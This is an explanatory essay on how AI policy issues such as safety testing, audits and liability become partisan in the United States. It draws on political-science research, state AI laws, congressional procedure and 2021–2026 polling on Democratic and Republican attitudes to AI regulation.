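# How AI Policy Issues Become Partisan, and What That Does to Safety Legislation

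## What does it mean for an AI issue to become partisan?

Partisan alignment is the process by which positions on an issue come to match party membership. In the United States, this has largely happened with abortion, gun control and same-sex marriage, where a politician's view is usually enough to guess their party. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer issue, and Americans argue about several aspects of it: job losses, data centres' electricity use, rivalry with China, and chatbots' effects on children. Each of these arguments could follow party lines or cut across them. Whether they do matters for laws meant to stop the most capable AI models from doing severe harm, because under divided government a federal bill normally needs votes from both parties.

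### The party gap

The simplest measure of alignment is the party gap in polls, which is useful but easy to misread. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a question.

The same partisan gap can appear in polls whether the parties' majorities agree or disagree. In one hypothetical poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans say the law should require outside testing of a powerful AI model before its release. In another, 56% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans say so. A headline about a "12-point partisan divide" would be accurate for both. But a Republican legislator who votes for testing does what nearly two-thirds of her party's supporters want in the first case, and goes against what most of them want in the second. If the parties are equal in size, overall support is 70% in the first poll and 50% in the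 second.

The gap can also grow while a bill keeps majority support in both parties. Suppose Democratic support rises from 76% to 90% while Republican support stays at 64%. The gap more than doubles, to 26 points, but most Republicans still support the bill. A widening gap is therefore decent evidence that opinion is aligning with party, but rather weak evidence that a bill has lost public support. Judging whether it has lost support also requires knowing the level of support in each party.

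### Four conditions that people call polarisation

In the most familiar sense, an issue is partisan when the parties want very different things. If one party wanted a federal licence for every large AI model and the other wanted no federal rules, a bill's sponsor would struggle to find a compromise. She would need enough votes in her own party, or an unrelated concession to trade for votes from the other.

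Sorting means that people with the same views end up in the same party, and it can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. The political scientist Morris Fiorina shows this in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an invented electorate of 300 people. At the start, the Democrats have 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans have the reverse, and 100 moderates belong to neither party. If the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans switch parties, the country still has 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives, but the parties no longer overlap. If instead every moderate becomes liberal or conservative and joins a party, but 30% of each party still holds the opposite view from the majority, the centre disappears and the parties are no better sorted than before.

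Fiorina interprets survey data up to about 2014 as showing that the American public had mostly sorted, while Congress had both sorted and lost its moderates. Other scholars dispute his claim about the public. The loss of each party's dissenting wing makes it harder to pass a bill, because a sponsor could once build a majority from a faction in each party. After sorting, the opinions she needs may be as common in the country as ever, but fewer people in the other party hold them.

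Party leaders can also divide on an issue while voters mostly do not. Fiorina's example is abortion. In a long-running survey, Americans say in which of six circumstances abortion should be legal. Ordinary Democrats averaged about 4.5 circumstances and ordinary Republicans about 3.5. Fiorina estimates that the delegates who adopted the 2012 party platforms were about six apart. He inferred this from the text of the platforms, since nobody put the survey question to the delegates, but the contrast would hold even if his estimate were somewhat off. He also finds that sorting rises with political involvement, so donors and activists differ more by party than casual supporters do.

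This pattern is the most likely to mislead someone who reads only polls. A testing requirement could have majority support among both parties' voters and still fail, because members of Congress also answer to their leaders and to primary voters. In an opinion piece, *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, Tomasky (2026) argues that fear of a primary challenge will keep Republican senators from crossing over in the numbers Democrats need. He is guessing about future votes, though the incentive is real. The pattern also gives a bill's sponsor some hope, because a leader who changes position has less to explain when voters have not taken sides.

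The last condition is dislike of the other side, which political scientists call affective polarisation. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) treats it as largely distinct from disagreement over policy. Its main measure is a survey "thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mostly because feelings towards the other party cooled, although the gap narrowed between 2012 and 2016. The paper also describes an experiment in which people chose between two students for a scholarship. About four in five partisans picked the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance of partisans choosing that student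 never passed 30%.

If members of Congress behave at all like the people in the experiment, a bill can lose votes because of who sponsors it. That is far from certain, since the experiment tested ordinary people and the prize was a scholarship. Still, the possibility gives a sponsor a reason to find a cosponsor from the other party before anyone has read the bill.

Sorting and dislike are probably connected, but researchers disagree about how. Mason (2015) argues that sorting itself makes partisans angrier and more biased than their disagreements on issues would explain. A later preprint, *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, uses data from 1952 to 2020 to separate sorting by attitudes from sorting by demographic group. It estimates that sorting by attitudes can account for 53% to 63% of the growth in dislike since 1980, and demographic sorting for no more than 2.5%. If that is roughly right,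 each further issue that lines up with party, including AI, may slightly increase the hostility the next bill faces.

### What counts as safety legislation

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Safety legislation means laws that require such developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, disclose the results or their safety plans to the public or a regulator, or report incidents that happen later. It also includes laws that require audits, in which an outsider checks the company's account, and laws that impose liability, so that a court can make the developer pay for severe harm.

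Bills often combine several of these tools. The FRONTIER Act, which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has a very similar framework, which the National Law Review says includes enforceable testing standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies on liability instead. Her draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer whose system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do.

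Many AI laws fall outside the definition. A deepfake law punishes whoever makes or spreads a fake image, a hiring law governs employers who screen applicants with software, and a data-centre law covers a building, its power supply and its neighbours. None of them requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. Some cases are harder to classify. Crowell & Moring files the CLAIM Act under cybersecurity, and some members of Congress want to ban the most advanced systems outright, a measure that has a safety purpose but goes well beyond testing and reporting.

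Distinguishing between categories of AI issues prevents bad inferences. On 9 November 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data-centre costs. That large majority doesn't show how the same 73 senators would vote on audits of AI models.

Six other issues compete with safety for attention, and any of them could pull a safety bill into a party fight or bring it allies:

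- **Jobs:** people disagree about how much work AI will replace, and whether government should slow the change, tax it or pay for retraining.
- **Data centres:** the dispute is over who pays for their electricity and water, and whether a community may refuse them.
- **Competition with China:** one argument is that rules on American developers would help Chinese ones, and a related one concerns which advanced chips American companies may sell there.
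- **Child protection:** lawmakers are deciding what chatbots and image generators may do when the user, or the person in the picture, is a minor.
- **Copyright:** writers, musicians and publishers want a say, and usually payment, when developers train models on their work.
- **Privacy:** the questions are what personal data companies may collect and feed into AI systems, and how far government may use those systems to watch people.

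### Where a bill can stop

In early December 2026, Republicans hold the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Their 53 to 47 Senate majority will shrink by one seat if Ohio's Sherrod Brown takes office before the session closes. Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, following the November elections. They will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 House members, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Donald Trump remains president until January 2029.

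The majority party chairs the committees, and the chairs decide which bills get a hearing and which witnesses to summon. The party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor for a vote. From January, Democrats can therefore question AI companies under oath without Republican votes. They can also pass bills in the House alone. A bill needs 218 votes if every member votes, so Democrats, with 259 members, could pass one even if 41 of them voted against it.

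The Senate is harder because of the filibuster, which blocks a bill by preventing debate from ending. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session after that, and the motion normally needs 60 votes. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republican votes even if every Democrat votes for cloture.

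They have two ways around this, neither very promising for AI safety. The first is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass changes to taxes and spending. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, named it as an option. An audit requirement for AI developers would probably not qualify, because it is neither a tax nor a spending measure. The second is to weaken or abolish the filibuster. Schumer said on 1 December that his caucus would discuss this "at great length". Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts five approaches under consideration and notes that the president could make any of them ineffective until 2029.

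Trump could veto a safety bill that Congress has passed. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 senators and 290 House members, or every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but he has since talked of making deals, chiefly on health care. The National Law Review describes his administration as opposed to binding AI safety mandates, so a standalone safety bill needs either Trump to change his position or enough Republicans to help override his veto.

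Sponsors can try to avoid that confrontation by attaching their measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorisation or a bill that funds the government. A president who dislikes the measure must then reject the whole package to block it. The outgoing Congress faces both the defence bill and a funding deadline of 11 December, according to Evans (2026), *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*. Opponents of AI regulation can use the same bills.

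Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter, can divide legislators who agree on safety requirements. A federal safety law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The National Law Review says that Democratic proposals generally set a floor, and it expects the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the standard companies must meet. Two senators could agree on every test and audit in a federal bill and still vote on opposite sides because one wants a single national rule and the other wants her state to keep its own.

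## By what steps does a new issue divide the parties?

Most theories of how an issue becomes partisan predate the current debate about AI, and they differ on who moves first. Some start with members of Congress, some with activists or voters, and one with the president. Nobody has tested them all on AI, but a study of state legislatures tested some of the same ideas on early AI laws.

### Leaders first, voters later

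*Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1989) explains how race came to divide the parties. In the 1940s and 1950s, Republicans in Congress had a slightly more liberal record on civil rights than Democrats, who included the segregationist South. The 1958 elections brought a group of liberal northern Democrats into Congress. In 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act, to run against Lyndon Johnson, who had signed it. Party activists moved apart on race, voters noticed that the parties now differed, and over the following years some voters changed their views or their party to match.

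If AI follows this sequence, Congress will divide years before voters do, so a small party gap among voters would be weak evidence of where the issue is heading. But Carmines and Stimson thought few issues complete the sequence, because many fade and others are too technical for most people to have a gut reaction to. Audits of AI models look technical in this sense, unlike a data centre at the end of the street.

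In *Racial Realignment*, Eric Schickler (2016) disputes that national leaders moved first on civil rights. He finds that northern Democratic voters and state parties had been moving towards civil rights since the late 1930s, under pressure from unions and Black voters, and that national leaders caught up decades later. Even the best-known case of leaders going first may therefore have begun with voters and state parties, so anyone following AI politics should probably look at state parties and unions as well as Congress.

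### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters which position belongs to their side. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains when such cues should affect opinion. People who follow politics closely receive more political messages. People reject a message that clashes with their values only if they know enough to notice the clash, and they answer survey questions based on whatever comes to mind first.

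So the most attentive voters agree most when leaders of both parties agree, and split furthest when those leaders split. Zaller's example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. By 1970, well-informed liberals had turned against it, while most well-informed conservatives had not.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen tested party cues directly by giving students a description of a welfare programme, generous in one version and strict in the other. Without party information, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. When told that their own party backed the programme, students supported it almost regardless of which version they had read. They also tended to deny that the party's view had influenced them.

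During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over whether workers should invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same voters several times and found that voters who learned where the candidates stood mostly kept their candidate and adopted his view.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) used the fact that Donald Trump often took both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue. They told some Republicans about his liberal position and others about his conservative one, and on average Republicans moved towards whichever they had heard. Votes in Congress can also act as cues. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* describes work by Hill and Huber in which people who learned how each party had voted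 on a bill moved closer to their own party's members.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether a party leader's opposition makes arguments less persuasive, in a large experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some people learned that Trump or Joe Biden, whichever led their party, opposed the position a message argued for. The leader's view shifted their attitudes, as MIT Sloan (2023) reported, but the message persuaded them about as much as it would have without that cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the results and found that they held up.

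Party cues also weaken when people distrust the reasons behind them. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which some people were told that their party had taken its position because of lobbying or campaign donations. They followed the party noticeably less. This could matter for AI, where companies spend heavily on both, but the finding applies only to voters who hear about the money.

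### Which party owns the subject, and what it joins

Issue ownership is the public's settled belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. John Petrocik argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996) that candidates try to make an election about the issues their party owns. Democrats traditionally had the advantage on social welfare, and Republicans on defence and crime. His main case was the 1980 contest between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan.

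Neither party obviously owns AI, because it touches subjects that belong to each. A politician who talks about AI and layoffs brings in the parties' reputations on jobs, while one who talks about AI and the Chinese military brings in their reputations on defence. Petrocik's theory explains what candidates emphasise better than what they oppose. Two parties can compete over which is tougher on crime while agreeing that crime is bad, and they could compete over AI safety in the same way.

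In *Party Polarization and "Conflict Extension" in the American Electorate* (2002), Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey found that the parties had moved apart on social welfare, race and cultural questions at the same time. They called this conflict extension. Many scholars had expected a new conflict to push older ones aside, with some voters changing sides in the process. Conflict extension appeared mainly among party supporters who knew that the parties' leaders differed on each set of issues, so the explanation again depends on cues from leaders. If AI goes the same way, it will become one more subject on which Democrats and Republicans know they disagree, and a safety bill will gain few allies from confusion about where the parties stand.

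### The president as a source of division

In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Frances Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators divided more sharply by party on issues the president had taken up, even when those issues had little ideological content. Sending people to Mars, for example, is not an obviously liberal or conservative goal. But once a president makes it his project, his party has a stake in its success and the other party in its failure.

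Presidents choose which bills to get involved in, so some of these votes might have been partisan anyway. Lee controlled for the subject of each vote, which reduces this problem, but presidents may still pick the most contentious bills within a subject. Her explanation doesn't require anyone to change their opinion of the policy, so Trump's statements on AI could divide senators who privately agree about testing and audits.

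### What happened in four state legislatures

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the point at which party conflict enters a new subject. They propose four triggers:

- **Problem definition:** the account of what is wrong that a bill is said to answer, such as secrecy or racial bias.
- **Policy tool:** the means the law uses, such as disclosure, audits or bans.
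- **Stakeholders:** the companies, campaigners, experts and others who take part, and how much each party trusts them.
- **Subsystem:** the established policy field in which the bill lands, such as policing, education or insurance, with its existing experts, lobbyists and party quarrels.

In December 2021 the researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. They also studied AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of the 19 laws created study groups or encouraged innovation, but six imposed rules. The researchers examined five of these six in four case studies and left out the sixth, an Alabama law on facial recognition, because they could not get enough of its records.

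In the survey, 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 96% agreed that AI needs careful management, though few politicians would probably disagree with that. The answers diverged on more specific questions.

| What legislators said | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
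| They would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |

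Most Republicans who didn't want formal regulation preferred softer oversight, in which government monitors companies and offers incentives. Only 8% of Republicans wanted companies to regulate themselves. Support for increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and the few who answered may have cared about AI more than their colleagues. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to be due to chance alone, but a gap of five or ten points could easily be. A finding of "no significant difference" in a sample this small doesn't show that the parties agreed.

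In 2019, Idaho Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Representative Hartgen denied that the software had a racial bias problem. A spokesman for the state's defence lawyers said that the existing cash bail system was the real unfairness and that the bill would obstruct its reform. Chaney and his allies then changed their argument, saying the problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee. It passed unanimously after its supporters removed the bias requirement and kept public access to the software's documents.

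The bill's most active supporters included the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when judges release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want rules on the software. An industry that AI threatened gave Republican legislators a reason to regulate AI.

Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill left its House committee without debate and won support from both parties. Under a 2021 amendment, employers who relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican who supported the amendment, called it "dipping our toe in the water". But a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it,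 although it contained no enforcement provisions.

A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their use of data and algorithms for unfair discrimination and report the results. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. Legislators argued about whether racial bias in insurance was widespread and whether markets or government should deal with it, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

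**Colorado, 2022.** A year later the state restricted facial recognition. Jacobson and colleagues describe a pause on new purchases by police and public schools, a working group, and interim rules. The measure was tougher than the insurance law, yet it won some Republican votes, including from people who had loudly opposed the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a trade association and one from the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. The association of police chiefs, an obvious potential ally of the companies, supported a pause.

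#### Subsystem shopping

The Colorado sponsors had put schools and police in the same bill. Jacobson and colleagues give this as an example of subsystem shopping, which means placing a new issue in the existing policy field where it has the best political chance. Unlike "venue shopping", an older term for choosing a friendly court, agency or committee, subsystem shopping is about choosing the subject people think they are arguing about. A bill about police surveillance brings up familiar party quarrels, but legislators can rely less on those quarrels to decide how to vote when the bill also covers children's classrooms.

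Supporters of the Idaho bill similarly presented it as a bill about government's use of technology. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms the state had used in Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes. The story interested legislators who had been hostile to a bill about criminal justice.

#### How much the cases prove

The explanation is plausible, but the cases don't show which trigger mattered. Colorado's two bills differed in problem definition, policy tool, witnesses and subsystem. Any of these differences might have brought the extra Republican votes, or Republicans may just dislike government surveillance more than they dislike insurers' pricing. The comparison does, however, count against the idea that stronger measures always produce more partisan votes.

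Illinois offers a better comparison because the state and the general subject stayed the same. But the amendment changed the requirement from notice to reporting, and the problem it addressed from secrecy to racial bias. Between the two votes, the murder of George Floyd in 2020 had also made race a more heated subject. The votes are therefore not enough to conclude that Republicans object to reporting as such.

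The paper questions how deep the early agreement went. It uses the term "pseudo-consensus" for a vote in which both parties support a weak measure for incompatible reasons. In Illinois, a Democrat might have accepted notice to applicants as a first step towards stronger rules, and a Republican because it cost employers little and implied that hiring by AI was acceptable. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice would give employers cover while doing nothing about discrimination. The unanimous vote in Idaho may also have hidden disagreement, since it came after the disputed part was removed.

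The paper acknowledges another problem with studying only enacted laws, which is that bills killed by party conflict never enter the sample. Idaho's bill survived because its sponsor gave something up, and Colorado's insurance bill survived because Democrats had the votes to pass it alone. A similar insurance bill in a divided legislature might have died, and the study would have missed it. The paper also lists as limitations its small number of cases and respondents, the short period it covers, and its focus on AI alone.

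The study's evidence is also limited for safety legislation, because it ends in 2022, before most legislators had used a chatbot, and none of the laws applied to frontier developers. Jacobson and colleagues believe that the opportunity for bipartisan work has since narrowed, as AI companies have learned to lobby and legislators have turned to stronger tools. That is a reasonable reading of later events, but their survey and cases can't confirm it.

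### Has anyone tested party cues on an AI proposal?

The obvious experiment is to show everyone the same AI proposal, tell some of them that Trump or congressional Democrats support it, and compare the answers. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

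People mostly moved against their earlier beliefs, with pessimists responding to the optimistic statement and optimists to the gloomier ones. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three points less willing to sign any petition about AI, and those still willing leaned more towards a balanced one. The authors conclude that making AI political reduced polarisation. By this they mean that people moved away from the petitions at either extreme, not that the gap between the parties narrowed. When they surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

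The result of this experiment suggests that arguments about AI don't automatically split people into opposing camps, which is mildly encouraging. But the politician in the experiment had no party, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the pessimist were a Democrat and the optimist were Trump.

Other experiments vary something other than which party endorses an AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, then asked about AI regulation, including a ban on powerful systems. It named the party of the candidates misusing AI but gave the ban no sponsor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied a rule's purpose, whether governments or companies wrote it, and whether it was national or international. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence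 and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental effects and found that good news reduced support for regulating AI. A trial that Wang (2026) registered in August, in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. It also has no party cue, and it has no results yet.

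Some survey evidence fits the theory that voters take cues from party leaders, but doesn't prove it. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found Democrats in the United States and Greens in Germany more supportive of four kinds of limits on AI output, in line with what their parties' leaders were saying. The leaders may have persuaded the voters, or people who already wanted such limits may have preferred those parties. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that average Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, just after Republicans had won the presidency and Congress. Its author suggests that people may trust a powerful new technology more when their own side is in government. If so, part of the gap could shrink or reverse when the other party takes power.

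### An invented bill on frontier audits

Suppose a Democratic senator proposes a bill requiring every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor before releasing a new model. The auditor would test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and the developer would publish a summary of the results. How might the four triggers affect the bill?

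She could define the problem as secrecy, since outsiders can't check what a company claims about its own model. A similar argument worked in Idaho. If she added a requirement to test for racial bias, Colorado's fight over insurance suggests that she would gain support from civil rights groups and lose it from Republicans. She might also talk about humans losing control of AI. Jacobson and colleagues found that new problems divide legislators less than new versions of old ones. That favours this argument, but none of their cases involved loss of control.

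Private auditors look less likely to divide the parties than a large new federal agency. In a survey of state legislators, 45% said they would support compulsory risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant party difference, but the parties split sharply over expanding government expertise. However, auditors whom the developers choose and pay may go easy on them. A bill's sponsor can let the government reject an audit or delay a release, which makes the law stronger but probably makes the vote more partisan. She may win a large majority by settling for a published safety plan, only to lose it when someone proposes audits again.

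The sponsor's witnesses also matter. Academics could explain the tests, and hospitals and banks could say that they don't want to pay for a developer's mistakes. The bail companies in Idaho show how useful a business ally can be to a sponsor who needs Republican votes. But she will probably face better-organised opponents than Colorado's sponsors did. A hospital about to buy an AI system may also side with its supplier.

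The choice of committee and the choice of examples both help determine which subsystem a bill enters. A bill about protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers enters cybersecurity, where both parties have reasons to act. If it is about unfair treatment of consumers, it enters a field where the parties have long disagreed. Autonomous weapons produced the widest party gap in the survey, so she would do well to keep the bill separate from them, even though defence might seem the natural field for a bill about dangerous technology.

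Even a sponsor who gets all this right can't control how the president responds. If Trump called the audits a Democratic attempt to hold back American companies, Republican senators would have a reason to vote no regardless of the bill's contents. If he endorsed them, he might bring over the Republicans she needs to reach 60 votes for cloture, but she would then have to keep Democrats from seeing the bill as Trump's.

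## Do voters divide by party over AI?

By 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were, and they trusted both the government and the AI companies less. Yet majorities in both parties supported most of the rules that pollsters described to them. These findings are compatible because worry, trust, and support for rules are different attitudes. A voter can enjoy using ChatGPT and still want the government to test the next model, or fear AI and expect any regulator to do a bad job.

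### Concern about AI

The longest series of polls comes from the non-partisan Pew Research Center. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Republicans used to be the more worried party, but Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that this reversed in June 2026. The figures below show the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, that was more concerned than excited.

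| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | 14, Republicans more concerned |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 13, Republicans more concerned |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 9, Republicans more concerned |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1, Democrats more concerned |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7, Democrats more concerned |

The 2026 wave had 3,488 respondents (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point gap in 2025 could easily have been due to chance, even with 5,023 respondents.

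The timing only partly fits the idea that Donald Trump caused the whole reversal. Republican concern had started to fall by August 2024, before he won the election. The Democratic trend fits better, because concern was the same in 2023 and August 2024 and rose only afterwards.

Most of the change in concern came from the ideological ends of the parties. Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely moved. The theory of party cues predicts roughly this pattern, because committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely. But the figures compare groups rather than individuals, so some of the change may come from people switching parties.

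Other questions about concern produce very different gaps. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In July, YouGov had found a gap of only 12 points on a similar question, with 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans agreeing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a gap of five points in June and July, when 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm the country over ten years. Democrats are probably the more worried party now, but any single estimate of the gap deserves little weight.

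### Trust in the government to regulate it

The partisan gap has shifted more on trust in government to regulate AI than on concern about AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and compared their answers with those from 2024. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The Republican share was 16 points higher in 2024, and the Democratic share was 13 points higher in 2026.

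The obvious explanation is that a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) supports this with a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults. Two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, while 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so.

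Confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI differs between political groups, which national averages don't show. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found in January that 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked this confidence, about the same as in 2023. But 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had it, making them one of the few groups in which a majority did.

Voters can distrust the regulator and still want regulation. Democrats are now the more distrustful party, but they also want more rules than Republicans do. Their distrust might affect which policy tools they prefer. A Democrat who doubts Trump's appointees could prefer a law that lets victims sue to one that relies on the commerce secretary's judgement, though these polls didn't ask about that choice.

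Neither party has issue ownership of AI. In the autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would do better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Almost everyone picked a party, but they may include people who trust neither and are only weakly attached to the one they chose.

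### Support for particular rules

The poll question closest to safety legislation comes from the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that argues for government action on the dangers of advanced AI. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it polled 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. According to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour. That is a 12-point gap, but if about 400 respondents came from each party, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.

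The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against, reviewed by experts from both sides, before asking for a decision. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. One proposal would make AI programs pass a government test before they help decide matters such as hiring, bank loans or medical care. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 79% ended up supporting the test.

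The participants came from online panels that people choose to join, and the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a response rate of 7.9%. Weighting can correct for age or party, but not fully for people's willingness to read policy briefings. The proposal also covers software that makes decisions about people's lives, which doesn't have to come from a frontier developer.

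*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Party made no significant difference after controlling for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. However, ideology is closely tied to party, so controlling for it may hide some of the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

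Ideology is now much of what separates the parties, so controlling for it also removes much of the difference between them. The unadjusted 12-point gap is the one that matters to a senator counting votes.

Several polls have asked about regulation more generally. Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution polled 1,000 likely Georgia voters in October (*Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, 2026). Annenberg asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. The Maryland researchers repeated their question on testing in the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and added one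 about a new federal agency.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | AI that makes important decisions about people should pass a government test | 81% | 84% | 3 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2026 | The same | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2026 | Congress should create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | 6 |
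| Fox News, May 2026 | The public interest should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
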